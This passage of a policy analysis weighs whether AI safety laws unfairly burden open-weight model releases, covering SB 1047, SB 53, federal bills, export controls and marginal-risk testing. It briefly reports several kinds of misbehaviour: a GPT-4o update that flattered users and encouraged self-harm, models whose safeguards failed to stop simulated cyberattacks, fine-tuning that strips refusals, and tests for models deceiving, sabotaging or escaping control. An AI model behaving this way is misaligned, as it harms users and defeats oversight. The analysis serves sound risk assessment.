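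The opposing argument is that SB 1047 would have prevented only a release that Meta ought not to make. The altered model would have to add materially to an attacker's ability to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If attackers could do the same with older models and ordinary hacking tools, Meta's release would not have materially enabled the attack. The attorney general's case would already have failed on that point, so the separate rule on publicly available information would not matter.

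Mowshowitz also argued that reasonable care does weigh costs against benefits, as in negligence law generally. Meta already owed the public reasonable care without SB 1047. It could have presented evidence about defensive uses, filtered attack material out of the training data, or offered the model through its own service first. If no precaution could reduce a serious danger to an acceptable level, Mowshowitz thought Meta needed a different business plan. He accepted that the bill might then hamper open models more than closed ones, but only because open models were more dangerous.

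Which case is right depends mainly on the test results. If the altered model gave little more help than a textbook, Meta could have published it after completing the paperwork. If it let an ordinary criminal black out a state, few people would defend publishing it. The difficult models are those in between, where experts disagree about how much the model would help an attacker. A closed competitor could have sold access to such a model and watched for abuse, while Meta would have had to risk a jury later disagreeing with its judgement. SB 1047 therefore probably would have placed a heavier burden on open release near the frontier, even after the August amendments. "Could not safely release" is too strong as a general claim, but a cautious board might still have decided against release.

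Nobody can measure this effect, because the bill never became law. Even if it had, Meta's next models, the two Llama 4 models released in April 2025, would not have tested it. According to their model card, both have 17 billion active parameters, and Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. By the usual formula, training took roughly 4.1 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick, each less than a twentieth of SB 1047's threshold.

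### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. His veto message did not mention open source. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by cost and size instead of the risks of particular systems. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

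Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, so his reasons for vetoing it don't support the claim that it covered too many small developers. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

Open source may still have influenced Newsom. On 17 September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he said he was concerned about the bill's possible chilling effect, particularly in the open-source community. He left this concern out of his official message twelve days later, so it was not one of his stated reasons for the veto.

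### How SB 53 avoided the dispute

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, and other experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It helped shape SB 1047's successor, SB 53, which Wiener expanded around similar ideas.

SB 53 has no general ban on releasing dangerous models and no shutdown or attribution duty. An open developer can write and publish the required risk framework before it releases the weights. The framework must also cover the security of "unreleased" weights, which implies that some developers will publish theirs.

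Meta could therefore publish the model in the power-grid example, with an honest report, unless it had promised in its own framework to withhold such a model. Even then, it could rewrite the promise first, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Open developers no longer have to fear that this statute will hold them responsible for a stranger's fine-tune. But California also gave up SB 1047's power to stop developers from releasing models they know are dangerous, unless their own published rules forbid the release.

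## Laws and proposals that name open-weight models

The simplest evidence that a law targets open-weight models would be a rule that names them and makes them harder to release. SB 1047 had no such rule, but several federal measures mention open release or would restrict the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open weights. Others exempt open-weight models from rules that apply to closed ones.

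| Measure | Effect on open weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's China bill (2025) | Restriction: bans imports of Chinese AI, downloads included | Not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Restriction, shared with closed models: open-source release requires federal testing | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Restriction, shared with closed models: publishing weights can require a new risk report | Not passed |
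| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Favour: no export licence for published weights | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Favour: federal encouragement | Policy, not law |
| White House testing framework (August 2026) | Favour: no pre-release testing | Voluntary and unpublished |

### Bans on Chinese models

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek published its R1 model. The bill would ban imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of American AI to China. Its penalties come from export-control law, so a wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

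Hawley's bill applies to models based on where they come from, so it would also cover a closed Chinese chatbot. In practice it would mostly affect open weights, because those are what American companies take from China and run themselves. Downloading DeepSeek V4-Pro from a Chinese server would probably count as importing it. It is less clear whether downloading a copy from an American server would, since that copy is already in the country. The export ban could be worse for American developers. When Amazon publishes weights, people in China can download them too, and a prosecutor might call that an export.

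Hawley also sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they complied with a federal testing programme, and Biometric Update notes that deployment includes an open-source release. Without that provision, a developer might argue that publishing a model's files was not deployment. Companies selling access to closed models would also have to comply.

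Interest in restrictions revived after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Some officials in Washington considered curbs on open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Tunisian site Noqta (2026) describes the idea as a limit on American access to Chinese open-weight models. The administration was divided. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, publicly championed open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

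The accusations against Moonshot were about how it built Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said the company had illegally acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips and improperly extracted data from American models through distillation. Both accusations would be just as serious if Moonshot had kept the weights private.

A ban would also be hard to enforce against users. In the nearest precedent, the Commerce Department barred the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 from selling software or sending updates to Americans. Antivirus software is of little use without updates, but a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 needs nothing more from Moonshot. A ban would be easier to enforce against cloud companies that host the model, since they are easy to find and the larger ones need a contract with Moonshot.

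The emergency-powers statute behind the Kaspersky ban also poses a legal obstacle, because it does not let the president regulate imports of "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied on that limit when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are informational materials.

### Why export law has little hold on published weights

The main American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or shares them with a foreign national. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Commerce used these powers against a closed developer in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even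 one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

If Anthropic had already published the weights, disabling its own service would have achieved little, and the order might have had no legal basis. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software that its owner has distributed widely. The exception applies to material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and weights that anyone can download under the MIT licence easily fit that description.

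The exception exists partly for a practical reason, which is that a licensing officer can examine a shipment to a named buyer, but a public download has no particular destination. Another reason is free speech, and the essay connects both this exception and the similar one for informational materials to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. In *Junger v. Daley*, a law professor challenged export rules that had kept him from posting encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights might get less protection, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works and nobody can read billions of parameters that way.

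Developers who release weights more cautiously may benefit less from the exception. If a laboratory gives its weights only to approved researchers and forbids them to share the files, export law could still apply because the laboratory has restricted further dissemination. The exception would probably cover the same files if the laboratory posted them for everybody. The EU's open-source exemption has a similar flaw, since developers can face more paperwork under a research-only licence than under a permissive one.

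Commerce could narrow the exception by regulation, as it has done for some encryption software, or Congress could do it by statute. A licence requirement for first publication might then stop Amazon from releasing its next model, but it would not stop Moonshot, which publishes from Beijing. The requirement would restrict American companies while leaving Chinese weights available to everyone, including the foreign users it was meant to exclude.

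The purpose of export controls on open models has shifted. When DeepSeek released R1, one side of the American debate worried about Chinese misuse of American open models, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. By mid-2026, officials were more worried about Americans adopting Chinese models, but export law was not designed to keep foreign products out.

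Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they apply at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips, which the government can restrict long before anyone publishes a model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress pushed that month to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill. Such controls affect both open and closed Chinese developers. According to a 2026 article in Just Security, export controls may buy time but probably cannot decide who leads in AI when open-weight releases and fine-tuning communities spread advances around the world.

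### What the FRONTIER Act requires when a developer publishes weights

The July FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the release requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The other examples in the U.S. House text are offering a new way to fine-tune the model and adding a new feature.

The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If the bill had been law when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model was large enough to be covered, Moonshot would have had to publish a report by 23 October, when it opened its API, and perhaps another by 4 November, when it published the weights. If it had also published the weights on 23 October, one report would have been enough.

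The second report depends on whether publishing the weights made a new assessment necessary. A developer could argue that it didn't if it had already tested the model with the safeguards removed, but the argument would be weak if it had tested only its hosted service, with filters and account bans in place. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set the criteria, and could treat every publication of weights as substantial or leave more to the developer's judgement.

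This clause is weak evidence of unfair targeting. It requires a report but not permission, and it treats publishing weights like changes that closed companies routinely make. It is also reasonable, because publishing the weights ends the developer's control over users, which makes any assessment that relied on that control out of date.

Two other definitions in the bill could matter more to open developers, though neither mentions open developers. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Licensed outside organisations would apply this test to the largest developers. An open developer in that group could point to the benefits for researchers and businesses that use its weights, so this test would favour it more than one based on risk alone.

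The other definition, of catastrophic risk, is less helpful. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not use this exclusion merely because an older open-weight model already gave the same instructions. For weapons, however, the bill counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", and the developer could still argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available. The drafters should say which reading they intend.

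### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that under the bill, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release.

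Hashim and colleagues mention no special rule for open weights in either bill. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention one either. It describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers for frontier models in general. Representative Don Beyer said in the announcement that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so open-weight developers have a chance to influence it.

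An approval requirement would probably affect open models more than closed ones, even if it never mentioned open models. A regulator that approves a closed service can usually withdraw the approval when testers find a flaw. It cannot recall published weights, so a careful official would want stronger evidence before approving their release. Approval could also give an open developer some legal protection, because the developer could show a court that the government had examined the model and found the risk acceptable.

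The bills need to specify who must seek approval for a modified copy of an approved model. Requiring separate approval for every substantially altered version would put small fine-tuners through a process meant for the industry's largest companies, but without any such requirement, somebody could evade the regulator by fine-tuning an approved model.

### Rules that favour open weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It excluded published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, since foreign buyers could download the open-weight model instead.

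Under the exclusion, an American company could have needed a licence to keep its unpublished weights on a server in India, but not to post the same weights publicly online. The practical effect would have been small at first, because no known open-weight model was above the threshold. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed federal agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight models. It proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The plan is a statement of policy and doesn't exempt anyone from a law.

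The administration's 2026 testing framework has a more concrete exemption. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review before release. White House officials explained the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August, and news organisations then gave three accounts of what it exempts:

- The Straits Times reported that open-weight models from Chinese companies would not be subject to testing.
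- Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, without limiting this to any country.
- Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies.

All three reports can be true if the framework exempts every open-weight model and the first and last describe only part of the exemption. If it exempts only Chinese models, the government would ask Amazon to submit the next Ergo for review but would not ask Moonshot to submit the next Kimi. If it exempts only American models, Chinese developers would be eligible for a voluntary programme that they would probably ignore. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check what it exempts.

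An exemption from voluntary testing had value because closed developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the testing was. The Commerce Department had already made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models, and OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. In MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five senators complain that such unpredictable interventions give customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models. On this evidence, federal policy in the summer of 2026 was harder on closed American models than on open ones.

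The exemption is difficult to justify on safety grounds, because it removes testing before release for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Officials had some practical reasons for it: Chinese laboratories are unlikely to submit their models, the best open-weight models are somewhat behind the best closed ones, and government testers can examine published weights without anyone's permission. Of these, only the gap between open and closed models is a reason not to test an American open-weight model before release, and it will stop being one if the gap closes.

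Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute think tank, proposes that laboratories using this protection should commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan is meant to produce more American open-weight models, but it would require testing before release. Companies might not find the exchange worthwhile, because they would give up control of the models they published.

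### The open letter of July 2026

Eight days after the release of Kimi K3, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counts 25 companies at its launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Microsoft's version of the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

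The letter asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers better access to computing power, to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks them not to treat distillation in general as theft, and to address unlawful copying of closed models through narrower rules. One bill that already takes a narrower approach, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would let companies share information about distillation attacks by foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026).

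The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in models they can inspect. They add that relying on a few closed models would leave the country with a few points of failure.

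An incident that same month supports the argument about defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of an attack carried out by OpenAI's models, security restrictions on commercial closed models blocked the work, according to Axios, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. Open models have a real advantage here, though closed developers could reduce it by giving verified defenders fuller access. The argument about finding flaws is weaker, because a fix does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

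The letter mainly argues against prohibition, which few of the proposals in Congress involve. It does not oppose testing before release, and it names no bill. Someone could sign it and still support SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules. Whether they could also support the MONITOR Act depends on the meaning of "premature", which the letter does not define.

At least one signer, the American company Reflection AI, already accepts that some models should stay private. It publishes its models' weights by default, but its safety framework allows it to withhold a model if severe risks could not be reversed after release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). Reflection used outside evaluators to help test its open-weight model Beam and published a report on 5 November rating the added risk as "limited"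 in all four categories assessed. It gave only vetted organisations early access to Laser, a tool that tests cybersecurity defences.

### Do closed laboratories want to regulate their rivals away?

In *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, Bolt (2026) argues that large AI companies are promoting federal regulation to limit open-source competition. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a motive to do so, since they earn money by selling access to models that only they control. Axios points out that cheap open alternatives could reduce their profit margins just as both prepare to go public.

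The companies' positions on SB 1047 do not fit the theory well. The bill would probably have made Meta more cautious about publishing its largest models, so closed rivals stood to gain, but OpenAI and Google opposed it, as did Meta. Anthropic asked for amendments that would have removed most pre-harm enforcement, which would have helped open developers too. After legislators made some of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill five months after xAI had published the weights of its first Grok model.

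On the day the 2026 letter launched, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed it, and called them the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Their signatures make a joint campaign by the closed laboratories less likely, but don't prove that the two companies would oppose every restriction, since signing a letter takes little effort and both also publish some open-weight models.

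Anthropic is the better candidate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them. He has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and proprietary models, and The Straits Times described the White House exemption as a setback for that effort. Such reviews would not single out open weights, but a company that sells only closed models would lose less from a decision that some models are too dangerous to publish.

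The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would have been of little use against competitors that release open weights. Small publishers of open weights would fall below the revenue and spending thresholds in the framework it was based on. According to Baker Botts, the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

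Safety advocates criticized the draft as too lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that it reads as if the company's business interests had won, and that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. If self-interest shaped the draft, Anthropic mainly wanted lighter rules for itself, and large open-weight developers would have benefited from the same rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to change the draft.

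Amodei's outline of 30 November is stricter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it includes mandatory risk assessments and independent testing, and would let the government block unsafe models. It also contains the measures that would hurt open-weight competitors most. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists a halt to shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, an end to remote access to data centres from China, and tougher action against distillation. These measures would make it harder for Moonshot and DeepSeek to train their next models. Amodei argues that a larger American lead would give companies time to develop AI more carefully, but Anthropic would profit from that lead whether or not he is sincere.

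OpenAI has also asked for measures against Chinese competitors. In March 2025 it proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. It then said it did not want to stop people from using models such as DeepSeek's, and that its proposal concerned the technology in foreign data centres. More recently it reportedly supported Illinois SB 3444, whose liability shield did not distinguish between open and closed developers. These positions fit a company that wants less legal risk for itself and less competition from China, but they do not show that it opposes open weights in general.

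The letter's signers have commercial interests. McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and that Microsoft sells cloud services to customers who want both open and closed models. Together AI and Fireworks AI, which also signed, sell access to models that other companies paid to train. Business models predict these infrastructure companies' views quite well but the closed laboratories' views poorly, since two of those laboratories opposed SB 1047 and later signed a letter defending open weights.

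## Whether heavier burdens on open release are unfair

An unequal burden is the hardest to judge of the four ways a law might target open-source developers, because a rule can burden one group more than others and still be fair. For example, a weight limit on a bridge affects hauliers and hardly anybody else, but they can't reasonably call it unfair, since heavy lorries cause the damage. They could complain if the limit were far lower than the bridge needs, or if it exempted one company's equally heavy lorries.

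Suppose two laboratories have equally capable models, and a law requires both to keep the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack low. One sells access to its model and can meet the standard by monitoring accounts. The other wants to publish its weights, so it may have to remove material from its training data, or delay or abandon the release. This heavier burden is fair if publishing the weights creates extra risk, the precaution reduces that risk enough to justify the burden, and no less restrictive precaution would work as well.

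The case for giving both laboratories the same duty depends on four claims: nobody can undo a release, a model's safeguards may not survive it, some releases add serious risk, and the developer is in the best position to prevent harm beforehand.

### Release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not withdraw those copies. The review's 22 authors come from more than one camp, and include researchers at Hugging Face and at the Center for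 AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047.

Open models are useful partly because their developers can't withdraw them after release. Developers of closed models can't undo every harm either, since shutting down a service doesn't repair a power grid that someone has already used it to attack.

These are good reasons not to treat permanence as a harm in itself, but permanence makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose a dangerous flaw takes a month to discover, and the model stays useful to criminals for two years. A closed developer can end the exposure after one month, while an open developer's model remains exposed for the full two years. A month spent looking for the flaw before release is therefore worth much more when the weights will be public.

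### Safeguards and training data

Casper and colleagues conclude that, with enough effort, people can remove the safeguards from any released model.

Gomes objects that closed models have much the same weakness when their developers let customers fine-tune them. A law that restricts only published weights would not address that. But a company that hosts a fine-tuned model still controls it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, rates hosted fine-tuning as riskier than ordinary API access but less risky than releasing weights.

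Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects a model for longer than teaching it to refuse, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks.

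Casper and colleagues describe several limits of filtering. In one 2025 experiment, a model trained on data filtered to remove information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. The filter also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had little effect. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific field. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can separate attacking computers from defending them, since both use the same skills.

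The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's reinforcement-learning tasks as well as its training text. This cut the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report on the release. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the new model's improvement.

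### How much risk a release adds

The relevant risk in judging fairness is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and keeps it from legitimate users.

In early 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess marginal risk. An assessor should identify the threat, work out how serious it already is without open models and which defences exist, and then look for evidence of what open models add. The assessor should then ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to studies of threats such as phishing, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to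 say how much open models added. By January 2025, experts broadly agreed that marginal risk was the right measure, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Developers and governments have since run tests that come closer to measuring it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add slightly to existing biological capabilities, and released the model.

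Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models in three ways before publishing them. Its staff checked for a wide range of harms, including in tests that used text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and cyberattacks, and attempts by the model to deceive or sabotage. The company also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, to see what the models could do if they didn't refuse. Those versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, so the company judged that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

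The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and with the strongest American models. One test used 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

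The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

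How much risk Kimi K3 added depends on which models it is compared with. It was far behind the closed American models, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which a criminal with an ordinary account cannot do. A criminal's realistic alternative was probably GLM-5.2 or another open model, and Kimi K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2. The British institute warned that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

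Marginal risk as a standard can also miss danger that builds up over a long series of releases. Each developer can truthfully say its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but if each release makes a certain attack 5% more likely, ten releases make it 63% more likely. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, as well as each new model.

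Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models have not yet caused a widespread catastrophe, but argue that waiting for one would be harmful. The clearest existing harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That harm is serious, but it does not justify duties for language models trained with 10^26 operations, because those duties would not cover most of the image models. On current evidence, a language model much less capable than the best open-weight ones adds little risk, while one that surpasses them could add a lot.

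### Is the developer best placed to act?

The same model can write a convincing sales email or a convincing phishing email, and the difference is who sends it and why. Slater makes a similar point, citing researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on how people deploy a model and on the systems around it. Banks, email companies and hospitals may be able to prevent more harm than a developer who cannot foresee every use.

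This is a good argument against making developers responsible for everything that happens downstream, but only they can filter the original training data, test the model before the public has it, or decide to withhold it. The argument for a duty before release therefore applies to dangers that a competent developer could find and reduce, but not to uses that nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

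Gomes warns that if governments restrict access to open models without offering an alternative, people may turn to informal channels or to providers that no Western regulator supervises. Many countries have few other ways to get capable AI under their own control. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 had the chips that advanced models need. This is a strong objection to bans but a weaker one to testing, since most models would still be released once tested.

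Careful developers also have to compete with careless ones. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A law in one country may cost its own developers sales without keeping similar models off the internet. But a careful developer might prefer a rule that binds its competitors too, because they could otherwise release what it holds back.

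Some of the Chinese developers, who are the most important competitors, are paying attention to the problem. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI recommend treating an ability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because developers can't control who uses open weights. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware. None of this guarantees caution, but at least one large open-weight developer accepts that open release calls for a wider margin of safety.

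### What heavier burdens put at risk

The Manhattan Institute notes that competition between hosts of the same open model pushes prices towards the cost of computing, and its paper shows that users have responded quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. On Hugging Face, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. A rule that discouraged only American releases could widen that gap.

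A law firm or clinic can run an open model on its own computers and keep confidential files there. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, which they cannot do through an API. Thinking Machines points out that researchers studying open weights learned how shallow many refusal safeguards are. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems, though the model's ability to find software flaws also makes it useful to attackers.

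These benefits are real but hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models add to the economy. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run, but this may be a poor guide to the value of open-weight models, which people can't read and repair the way they can software.

Much of the benefit of an open release goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose a release would earn a laboratory $5 million, save other businesses $40 million and cause an expected $10 million of harm to strangers. The release is worth making, because its benefits total $45 million. But if the law charges the laboratory for the harm and gives it no credit for the savings, the laboratory would lose $5 million by releasing the weights, so it keeps them private. This is the best economic argument that a neutral rule can be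 unfair to open developers. A closed developer can charge its customers for much of the value it creates, so it can more easily pay for precautions.

A government could help pay for the benefits of open release instead of excusing the harm. For instance, it could give the laboratory computing time or free testing while requiring the same precautions from everyone.

### An economic model of openness rules

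Qiu and colleagues use game theory to predict how developers respond when a law regulates open models more lightly. In their game, a developer has a general-purpose AI model of a given quality and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). A specialist, such as a medical software company, then pays to improve it for one field, and the two bargain over the revenue. The regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open-source. A developer whose model falls below that level pays a penalty, which represents the cost of duties that open-source developers avoid.

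Openness shifts costs between the two companies. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply but has to run it on its own machines. The developer saves on hosting and gains reputation, but it loses sales and has to pay for documenting the model and managing the risks of releasing it. If the quality of the finished product stays the same, the developer will open its model only if:

penalty > required openness × (lost sales + release costs − reputation gained − hosting saved)

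Suppose that by fully opening its model, a developer would lose $60 million in sales and spend $40 million on the release, but gain $10 million in reputation and save $10 million on hosting. The net cost is $80 million. If the law requires an openness of 0.5, complying costs half of that, so the developer will open its model only if the penalty exceeds $40 million.

The effect of such a rule depends on the model's initial quality. In one example with a weak model and no regulation, the developer keeps the model almost entirely closed, and each company earns just under 0.05 units. A suitable rule makes both better off, because the specialist can improve the model and there is more revenue to share. With a model ten times as good, each company earns about 0.49 units without regulation, and requiring more openness helps the specialist but hurts the developer.

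Badly chosen rules can also hurt both companies. If the law requires a lot of openness but the penalty is too small to deter the developer, it pays the penalty and keeps the model closed. If the openness requirement and the penalty are both very high, the developer may not offer the model at all.

In this model, the penalty falls on closed developers, as it does under the EU's open-source exemption, so the model doesn't directly test the complaint about heavier burdens on open ones. But the formula suggests that such burdens would discourage open release. If a safety law added $20 million to the release costs in the example, the developer would stay closed unless the penalty exceeded $50 million, instead of $40 million. Some developers would publish less, and specialists would lose some of the benefit.

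The model has only two companies and leaves out competition between developers. It also assumes that more openness and better performance are generally good, although the paper acknowledges that a real regulator must consider safety. The model helps show who pays when open release becomes more expensive, but not whether the extra safety is worth the cost.

### Designs that could reduce both problems

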